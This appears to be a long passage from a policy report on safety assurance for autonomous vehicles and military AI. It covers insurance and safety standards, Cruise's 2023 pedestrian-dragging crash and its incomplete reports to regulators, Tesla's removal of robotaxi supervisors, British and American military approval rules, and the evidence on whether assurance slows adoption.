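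Insurers also have to decide how far a good record applies in a new place. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem with credibility weighting, in which an insurer combines a fleet's own record with broader data and relies more on the fleet's record as it grows. Waymo plans to launch in London and Munich with the insurer Allianz Partners, and miles driven in Phoenix are only partly relevant there. Allianz can charge a higher premium to cover the uncertainty, but that doesn't protect pedestrians.

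An insurance policy therefore can't replace assurance. The school-bus fault caused no collisions and so led to no injury claims by third parties, which means an insurer looking only at its payments would have had no reason to object. Even a deadly fault may be affordable. Suppose a fault kills one extra person every 100 million miles and each death costs $10 million. That would roughly double the death rate of an average driver but cost only 10 cents a mile. A robotaxi company could add that to its fares and leave the fault in place.

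### What "safe enough" could mean

The simplest standard is that driverless cars should cause less harm per mile than human drivers do on average. Waymo meets it by a wide margin for injuries on city streets. A great advantage of this standard is that anyone with the data can check it. Insisting on perfection instead would leave more people in cars with worse drivers.

The average driver is a low bar, however. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, calls it "way too low" in its report on the study by Teoh and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't by itself make a car safe. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be fairer to people who drive carefully, but researchers don't know how many miles such people drive, so they can't calculate a rate.

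British safety law applies a different test: a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must add a protective measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if its car already drives far better than a human. If Waymo could prevent most school-bus violations by changing its routes for two hours a day, it would have to do so or explain why the cost was excessive. The test encourages ensurance directly, but outsiders can apply it only if the company reveals which improvements it considered and rejected.

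Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, would add conditions that a car must meet however good its average safety record is. One is that the car must not drive negligently. A court would not excuse a driver for passing a loading school bus just because they had avoided many other crashes, and Koopman and Widen think the same should apply to a computer driver. The condition would be harsh if any single mistake counted as negligence, but it is easier to defend when a fault continues after the company knows about it.

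Another condition is that driverless cars should not shift risk onto more vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars kill 10 people in cars and 40 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrian deaths double, even though the pedestrians never chose to ride in the cars.

Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift for pedestrians as a whole, whose injury crashes fell by 93%. For cyclists, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% higher than human drivers'. Their figure comes from only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for children, the group that its school-bus failures put at risk.

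## Cruise and Tesla: when outsiders cannot check the evidence

Waymo publishes its crash data and methods, so outside researchers can test its claims. The evidence from two of its rivals, Cruise and Tesla, is harder to check. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, lost its California permits after it failed to tell regulators about the worst part of a crash. Tesla began its robotaxi service with employees in the cars and has since removed most of them, but the public has little evidence of how the cars would have driven without them.

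### The San Francisco crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a San Francisco crosswalk against a red light. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car started to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped for a moment, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

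The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. Its findings form an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. It traced the dragging to several errors:

- Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could see only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car.
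- The software therefore treated the crash as a side collision and pulled over, when it should have made an emergency stop.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.
- A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software didn't keep track of them.

The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The software never recognized that a person was underneath.

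Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, but here it created a new hazard. Road mileage was unlikely to reveal this hazard, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A good hazard analysis could have revealed it by covering what the car would do with a person underneath it.

### What Cruise left out

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials that day. Notes from one preparatory meeting called the dragging "the biggest issue".

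Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection probably stopped people from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the car move a second time and asked about it.

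A bad connection can't explain why Cruise omitted the dragging from both its one-day and its ten-day written reports. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, from September 2024, records that the agency asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November. NHTSA did have a copy of the video from the first day, which is some evidence against a plan to hide the dragging altogether. Journalists saw only a shorter video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

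### Why a software fix was not enough

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It doubted that the cars could respond safely to a crash involving a pedestrian, and it said that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the agency to judge their safety.

Cruise dealt with the driving fault quickly. By 2 November it had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still, and it recalled 950 vehicles. This was ensurance, but the DMV also needed assurance that the update worked, and most of the evidence would have to come from Cruise. The DMV's conditions for restoring the permits included proof that Cruise had tested its changes and an explanation of why it hadn't shared complete data.

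A simple calculation shows how one omission can damage trust in everything else. Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that a company reports all its serious problems. A company like that might still leave one out by mistake 1% of the time, while a company that reports selectively leaves out half of them. After discovering one omission, the regulator should be only

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 28%

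sure that the company is open. Its earlier reports without serious problems also become weaker evidence, because a selective company would have produced many of them anyway. Cruise did go back through its past crash reports, and it added missing details to four of them. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. The firm didn't interview the regulators. GM was also a client, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

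In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel's finding was provisional, so Cruise's admission doesn't strictly contradict it. But regulators would be unwise to treat a company-funded investigation as conclusive.

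Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke its terms. NHTSA also required reports every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and the benchmarks Cruise used to decide whether to expand. Losing the permits cost far more than the fines. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in San Francisco, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into the company. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause.

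### How Tesla removed its supervisors

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat who could stop the car. It began removing these supervisors in January 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs in August that the whole Austin fleet was running without them.

Tesla's driverless mileage then rose quickly. In early September, Tesla announced a total of 1 million miles, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). By late October, its best week was 558,000 miles, according to Tesla's own figures, reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). By comparison, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring.

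The size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet is uncertain. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates it at 1,000 cars, counting both the Model Y and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. A month earlier, the agency gave the same estimate for the Cybercab alone, so the number is rough, and it doesn't show how many cars are carrying passengers. If Tesla's cars drove about as far per week as Waymo's, Tesla would have needed roughly 600 of them for its best week.

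Chief executive Elon Musk said at the shareholder meeting on 3 December that Tesla staff still move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

### The case for learning under supervision

A good argument for Tesla's approach is that real roads present situations that nobody thought to include in a simulation. If a person is ready to step in, the software can make mistakes there without hurting many people, and engineers can correct those mistakes before the company removes that person. A company that waited for complete proof would find some problems later and leave people with human drivers in the meantime. Waymo and Aurora also started with trained people in their vehicles and removed them later.

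Tesla has far more supervised driving to learn from than its robotaxis provide, because its customers use and must supervise a related system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) gives Tesla's figure for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with FSD engaged. Teslas without any such assistance crashed about once every 963,000 miles.

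These figures may show that a driver and FSD together are safer than a driver alone, though drivers may also choose FSD on easier roads. They don't show how safe FSD is alone, because the driver corrects some of its mistakes. Supervision doesn't prevent every crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on. The records are redacted, so readers can't easily judge whether the software contributed.

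### What a supervisor hides

Suppose the software would crash r times per mile alone, and a supervisor prevents a share c of those crashes. The public then sees a crash rate of

r × (1 − c).

If a fleet's software would crash every 10,000 miles and supervisors prevent 95% of those crashes, the fleet crashes once every 200,000 miles. A fleet whose software would crash every 100,000 miles has the same crash rate if its supervisors prevent half. Without supervisors, the first fleet would crash ten times as often as the second.

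To judge how safe Tesla's software is without its supervisors, outsiders need to know how often the supervisors stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't. A few months after the Austin launch, Electrek noted that there was no data on how often the supervisors prevented crashes. The closest public substitute was a website where owners recorded problems with FSD. Fortune (2025) reported that owners using software from May 2025 had to make a critical intervention about every 340 miles. If one in 100 of those interventions prevented a crash, the software alone would have crashed about every 34,000 miles. If it was one in 1,000, the figure would be about 340,000 miles. Outsiders can't tell from the owners' records which figure is closer, and the software has changed since.

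Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo competes with Tesla, but it has a point, because supervised driving can look almost finished while the supervisor is still preventing the worst crashes.

### What happened without them

Removing the supervisors provides a direct test, and Tesla does fairly well on the available figures. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counts 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, nearly all with supervisors. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal data over nearly 2 million miles to the end of September, or about one every 80,000 miles. The figures show no jump in the crash rate after the supervisors left,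 although Tesla may also have improved the software or started with easier routes.

Motorhead describes a surge in crashes in August and September, but mileage was growing even faster. There were 18 driverless crashes in about 1 million miles through the end of August, and six in almost as many miles in September. The crash rate seems to have fallen by more than half. The September count could still rise because companies can amend their reports, as Tesla did when it added an injury to one five months late.

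Comparisons with human drivers need more care, because robotaxi companies must report many crashes that nobody would report to the police. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one such Tesla crash, with an SUV at 0.4 mph. EVXL compares Tesla's rate with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. Electrek counted one reported Waymo crash per 98,600 miles, so by EVXL's method Waymo would look about five times worse than human drivers. The fairer comparison by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed much less often than people do.

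Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. A machine-written brief from DoNews (2026), *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*, gives its main figures: about 3.1 million miles with no injuries, compared with nine injury crashes expected of human drivers. If that benchmark is right, cars no safer than human drivers would almost never achieve this result by chance. However, Motorhead's count includes a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital. The two accounts can both be correct only if they cover different things. Even with one injury the result would be strong, so the main question is whether the benchmark fits the streets and hours in which the cars drove. In July Tesla had claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Its driverless cars had been crashing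 about three times a month, so the claim depended on what Tesla counted as "notable".

Remote operators complicate the record further. Motorhead found five crashes in which a person was driving the Tesla remotely, three of them since January. In at least four, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because takeovers without collisions don't produce crash reports. Working out how often takeovers end in collisions would require the total number of takeovers.

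NHTSA has two recent inquiries into the robotaxis. One, opened on 9 October, examines a petition that alleges they speed in active school zones. The petition offers three video links as evidence, and NHTSA has not decided whether the allegation justifies a full investigation. The other is an audit of the Cybercab, opened on 3 September, the day the car began commercial service. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) asks what data Tesla relied on and whether it decided that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

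### What each company made public

| Company | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Quinn Emanuel's report and parts of Exponent's analysis | Details of how the car detected and classified collisions |
| Tesla | Driverless miles, and totals for injuries and opened airbags | How often supervisors prevented crashes; for months, its descriptions of crashes |

EVXL reported that in February 2026 Tesla was still withholding every crash description in NHTSA's database as confidential business information, while Waymo, Aurora and others provided theirs. By November people could read Tesla's descriptions, and Motorhead discovered the role of the remote operators from them. In two of the five reports, Tesla hadn't marked a remote operator in the field provided.

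Companies have good reasons to withhold software details, which could help competitors, and crash videos, which can invade a victim's privacy. Neither reason applies to a monthly count of how often supervisors or remote operators took control.

### Who must see the evidence

A regulator can see evidence that a company doesn't want to publish, but how much it sees depends on where the car drives:

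| | California | Texas | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The DMV, plus the utilities regulator for paid rides | The state's own DMV | The transport secretary |
| What the company must provide | Applications for separate permits to test with a driver, test without one and deploy | Mainly its own statement that the car meets the legal requirements | Evidence that the car can drive safely and legally without anyone watching over it |
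| Status in December 2026 | In force; Waymo may sell driverless rides, but Tesla may not | Permission required since May 2026 | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

California's approval process takes the longest to complete. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles there before it received its commercial driverless permit, according to EVXL, while Tesla had recorded 562 miles since 2016. For years, the state also required companies to report how often test drivers took over, a type of figure that is missing for Austin. But companies decided which takeovers to count, and the Cruise case showed how much the DMV relied on their honesty.

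In Texas, a company declares, among other things, that its car can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. The state can suspend permission if the cars endanger the public. Relying on declarations lets companies start sooner, but officials can't tell from a declaration how much of a good record was due to supervisors.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with that problem more directly. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or watching it so they can step in immediately. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold important safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The government planned to allow small passenger services from spring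 2026, ahead of the full scheme, so there is little experience yet of how strictly officials will apply these rules.

A criminal penalty helps only if someone discovers the omission. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Regulators could rely less on such luck by requiring cars to send them the complete video and sensor record automatically after any injury. Before a company removes its supervisors, regulators could also demand the log of every takeover, choose a random sample, and have independent engineers simulate what the car would have done without the takeover.

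## Military autonomy: who accepts the risk and on what evidence

Cruise had to convince a regulator that could take away its permits, whereas a defence ministry often buys, tests, approves and uses an autonomous system itself. The people who judge the evidence may therefore work for the organisation that wants the system. Britain and the United States both have rules about who must examine the evidence and how senior the person accepting the risk must be.

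### What war changes

In war, an enemy tries to make the system fail, so a correct test result can stop predicting how the system will perform. Suppose a drone's software recognises military vehicles but misses half of those painted in one unusual pattern. If one test vehicle in 500 has that pattern, the software misses one in 1,000 overall. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it can repaint all its vehicles, and the software will miss half of them.

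The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, calls the gap between civilian and military conditions the "military delta". A team that buys a civilian robot must identify this gap and test how much it reduces the robot's performance.

Testers can jam radios and set out decoys, but they can only test against tactics they have thought of. Scott Sanders of Forterra, which makes self-driving systems for military vehicles, says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends* that nobody can test AI exhaustively because data change, adversaries adapt and communications fail.

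Waiting for better evidence can also lead to deaths, because people may have to clear mines themselves while a mine-clearing robot awaits approval. Auto GCAS stays inactive when it can't determine whether a fly-up would help, but uncertainty about an incoming missile doesn't make it safe for a ship's defences to do nothing. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, therefore aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It explicitly rejects minimising risk by never engaging targets.

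### Britain's JSP 936

JSP 936 covers most AI in British defence, from autonomous vehicles to language models that handle personnel matters. A team assesses the ethical risks, including physical harm, at the start of a project and again after any major change. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Risk that remains | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
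| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army |

The rating assumes that every safeguard is in place and works as intended. Suppose a system that suggests targets would be a severe risk by itself, but only a moderate one if an officer checks every suggestion. The Army could then approve it without going higher, even if busy officers accept almost every suggestion. European drone rules give no credit for a parachute supported only by a declaration, and the ministry would be wise to treat its own safeguards the same way. JSP 936 does give special attention to AI that applies physical force and to novel and contentious uses.

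JSP 936 requires much of the same evidence as AMLAS, including tests at the limits of the operational design domain, independent verification data and monitoring in use, but it adds requirements that account for an enemy. The team must show that the AI behaves safely outside its design conditions, where an enemy may deliberately push it. The team must also analyse security threats, such as an adversary corrupting the training data. After an update, the team must test both old and new behaviour.

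If AI replaces a person, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. But JSP 936 says the ministry must not adopt AI when the uncertainty is too great. If a system already in use behaves unacceptably, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### Who signs in Britain

Each of 17 defence organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who sets up its controls and submits an annual statement backed by evidence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers don't test or certify systems. Yet JSP 936 requires the receiving organisation's officer to understand and accept the risk when a system moves from developers to users. The officer therefore depends on technical staff to explain the risk, and in their statements all the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest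 challenge. Without enough of these staff, officers risk repeating the mistake of the Nimrod's project team, which accepted work it hadn't properly examined.

After Haddon-Cave's report, the armed forces also created a separate chain of command for risk to life. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe the Royal Navy's version in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* The more serious the risk, the more senior the "duty holder" who must accept it. A commanding officer may break the rules in an emergency if the breach is justifiable, but remains accountable for it.

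Equipment authorities show that a ship is safe to operate, and separate training authorities ensure that its crew can operate it safely. An autonomous ship takes over some of the crew's judgement, but the training authorities don't have the expertise to check the data it learned from. Spayne and colleagues propose a third test, whether the system is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still checking their model through interviews, so it was not yet proven. They also expect that some autonomous systems will never pass, which is a good reason to ask early whether a simpler machine would do.

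The ministry says JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A year after publishing it, the ministry said its progress was at a "formative stage". The Defence AI Centre has since turned the policy into a practical handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon calls an important guide to what the ministry expects from suppliers.

### America's Directive 3000.09

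Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous functions, but not unarmed drones. Its senior review applies to most weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. There are two deployment gates:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
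| Human judgement | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and procedures support this |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
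| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first review takes place while the design is still cheap to change, unlike the Nimrod's safety case.

Before fielding the weapon, the military must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. After each update, the directive requires new tests, automated wherever feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work as well as before. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

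The three officials decide whether the military may field a weapon. Commanders must then use it within the limits of its testing and approval. Even a careful approval can fail to protect people if a commander uses the weapon in a setting very different from those it was tested and approved for.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review. They include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

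Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet required the senior review. This could mean that the exemptions were too broad, or that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. Either way, there was no record to judge the reviewers' strictness by. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision made the process much clearer without adding major new limits.

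### Fewer testers and faster adoption

The directive relies partly on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the armed services that buy weapons. The office approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were realistic enough.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

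Removing duplicated work would speed up testing without weakening the evidence. But an independent reviewer needs enough people to read the evidence and watch the tests. The armed services can still test their own weapons, but they also want them to pass.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then pushed the department to adopt AI much faster. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as people intend. In a dispute the following month, Anthropic considered current AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons and the US government disagreed, according to *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade association techUK. The article calls this an assurance failure because the military had no independent way to evaluate the system. Better tests could have shown both sides how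 often the system failed, but the two sides would still have had to agree on how many failures were acceptable.

Britain is also speeding up its adoption of military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff from Defence Secretary John Healey and other leaders, says that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its military advantage. The government launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce at the same time. Its announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, says that the taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" but will still follow strict assurance processes. Both can be true if the exemptions concern purchasing and hiring, but the announcement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether any affect safety evidence.

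In his letter, Healey also promises to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Shared testing tools could save a lot of repeated work, but they couldn't replace tests for a particular use, because a model that summarises reports well may be poor at recognising tanks.

### Who can supply the evidence

Faster adoption requires more people who can check AI. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, asked why Britain has too few of them. They reviewed government guidance and public information about the market and held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. The study covers the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police.

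The intelligence agencies adopted AI early and built their own expertise. Interviewees found "pockets of excellence" in the armed forces but described AI assurance there as immature. One said that people in the forces see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery.

The barriers affect both sides of the market:

| Problem | For firms selling assurance | For defence organisations buying it |
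|---|---|---|
| Standards | They can't easily demonstrate the quality of their work | They can't easily tell good providers from bad ones |
| Secrecy | They rarely see the data or learn how the military will use the AI | They can choose only from suppliers with the right clearances |
| Money | Short contracts make it risky to invest | Funding is scarce and purchasing is slow |
| Skills | Few people understand AI, law and defence | Buyers may not know what evidence to request |

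Some buyers also assume that anything they buy has already gone through assurance. If the supplier assumes that the ministry will check the system, the system may go unchecked.

Karner and colleagues recommend clearer requirements for each sector, training for decision-makers and buyers, better ways to share good practice, and certification for assurance providers. They also want a market that serves both beginners and experienced organisations. These are sensible responses to the barriers, but 15 interviews can't show how common each barrier is, and firms that sell assurance would benefit from a larger market.

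One official suggested that the government set the criteria, suppliers provide evidence that their systems meet them, and the government then either check the systems or hire someone else to do so. This would stop suppliers from judging their own evidence, as Aurora did. But this would work only if the government had enough experts to set good criteria and recognise weak evidence.

QinetiQ, which was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, now runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. Its long experience is valuable, but the ministry still needs to check that the company's testers have the time and freedom to object.

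### What suppliers say

Suppliers disagree about how much proof they should have to provide, and their arguments often suit their businesses:

| Supplier | What it sells | Its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Forterra | Self-driving systems for military vehicles | Proof adds cost and time but "creates a moat" |
| Joby | Aircraft and autonomous flight systems | Proof slows early development but produces a more secure system |
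| UAV Navigation | Drone autopilots | Costs and delays hit hardest during late integration and acceptance |
| Thales | Defence systems | The military should require "minimum viable assurance" |
| Frazer-Nash | Engineering advice, including AI assurance | Evidence should be proportionate because standards lag behind |

The first three arguments come from Inside Unmanned Systems, which reports that new Pentagon guidebooks call for much more evidence from suppliers. Sanders's "moat" means that products that pass will be in demand and those without good evidence have no future. This gives suppliers an incentive to make safer products. It also helps established companies, because a small competitor may have a better vehicle but be unable to afford millions of test miles.

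Thales' *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force* (2026) recommends that assurance begin early, vary with the risk and continue after deployment, so that it doesn't become a late obstacle. It also proposes that regulators, suppliers and military users work in joint teams. Such teams could find problems while they are still cheap to fix, but a regulator who has helped to design a system may find it harder to reject.

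Frazer-Nash's *Responsible Autonomy* (2026) argues that the military often can't wait for perfect standards and should make informed decisions with the evidence available. The article ends by offering the company's own assurance services, but its argument is reasonable, because demanding the same proof for every system would waste time on low-risk ones. However, neither Thales nor Frazer-Nash explains how to calculate the minimum evidence needed. Unless that minimum is set in advance, a team under pressure can decide that whatever evidence it already has is proportionate.

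*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) organises the evidence around explicit claims from development onwards, aiming to combine speed with rigour. This should save time because engineers won't have to reconstruct their reasoning just before deployment, but the tests themselves will still cost money. The British Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the panel considered the point that "Responsible AI is not free", and include technical assurance among the things to budget for.

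### Five drones or a thousand

How much evidence a system needs depends partly on how much the military will use it. Suppose an army unit wants to try five reusable surveillance drones for 200 hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. If the trial goes well, the army plans to buy 1,000 drones and fly each for 300 hours a year for ten years, a total of three million hours.

Engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design contains a fault that would kill someone once every 100,000 hours. A series of tests would have a 50% chance of finding it, and the engineers could then fix it:

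| | Trial | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 1,000 | 3 million |
| Expected deaths if the fault exists | 0.01 | 30 |
| Expected deaths, given a 10% chance of the fault | 0.001 | 3 |
| Expected deaths the tests would prevent | 0.0005 | 1.5 |

The same tests are worth 3,000 times as much for the fleet as for the trial. If testing would delay the trial by six months while soldiers did dangerous scouting on foot, the army could reasonably start the trial without the tests and keep the drones away from crowded places. Skipping the tests before buying the fleet would be much harder to justify.

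In practice the army would probably ground the fleet after a few deaths, so the total might never reach 30. But grounding every drone at once could leave soldiers without surveillance when they most need it. Ten years of use also gives an enemy time to capture drones and look for a weakness they all share.

A successful trial would provide little of the missing evidence. By the arithmetic used for the warehouse detector, 1,000 hours without a crash would rule out only rates above about one crash in 330 hours. At that rate, the fleet would crash about 9,000 times.

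An armed drone may need strong evidence even for a single flight, because one mistaken attack could kill many people. Directive 3000.09 covers armed systems, and it leaves out surveillance drones whether the army has five or 1,000. JSP 936 covers AI that recognises objects in surveillance images and requires a new risk assessment when a project's scope changes materially. To make sure this happens, the approval for the trial could limit the number of drones and flying hours, so that the army would need a new decision before buying the other 995.

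## How much assurance slows adoption, and what delay costs

Testing the army's drones before the trial would have left soldiers scouting on foot for another six months. Developers of civilian systems often complain that adoption now depends less on what a machine can do than on how long it takes to prove it safe. The policy memo from the Knudsen Industrial Strategy Fellowship calls certification a "primary obstacle" to wide deployment in the United States. It adds that investors see autonomy as riskier because there is no predictable path from a prototype to a large business.

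Researchers who want more assurance accept part of this. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people often see assurance as a drag on innovation, added after the "real work" of design. The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* lists the risks of leaving assurance problems unsolved, which include being unable to deploy a safe system and deploying an unsafe one.

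### What surveys and timelines show

The best support for the complaint comes from McKinsey's 2023 survey of industry leaders, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, in which about 60% of respondents named regulation as the biggest bottleneck to adopting autonomous vehicles. The figure for technology was 32%, up from 26% in 2021. But regulation covers more than assurance, since it includes bans such as California's former ban on testing heavy driverless trucks.

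In McKinsey's next survey, reported in *Where to next*, high costs ranked first among "pain points" in development, with liability and regulation in the middle. According to the transport site Movemnt, 91 decision-makers answered it in January 2025. The earlier survey had asked about bottlenecks to adoption, so the change in ranking doesn't show that regulation had become less of an obstacle.

When companies blame cost for slow adoption, part of that cost may be assurance. McKinsey suggests that companies may have underestimated the cost of verification and validation. Its experts think that developing, testing and validating software costs four to seven times as much for robotaxis and driverless trucks as for simple driver assistance.

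Respondents to surveys about robots also rank cost first. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that 73.4% of developers in one survey named it the greatest barrier, with safety and reliability second. In Electronic Specifier's *QNX*, British executives named initial cost (50%), maintenance and downtime (35%) and a lack of skilled workers (34%). Smart Cities Dive describes an older survey in which technology and car industry officials and regulators ranked liability first and consumers' perception of safety second. These surveys record people's beliefs about the barriers, and the answers vary with the machine and the question.

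Project dates would be better evidence, but they rarely separate the causes of delay. Aurora's figures don't show how much of its 16-month delay was due to unfinished software and how much to unfinished proof. Auto GCAS took 16 years to get from an ordinary F-16 to the fleet, largely because of hardware costs. Drone regulators publish approval times, but they start counting when the application arrives, after the operator has done most of the work.

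To measure how long assurance delays adoption, researchers would need to know when engineers stopped changing a design and when somebody accepted the evidence for it. Without those dates, the claim that assurance determines how fast systems are adopted is plausible for drones flying beyond the pilot's sight, which can't take off without approval, but much weaker as a general rule.

### Jobs and public trust

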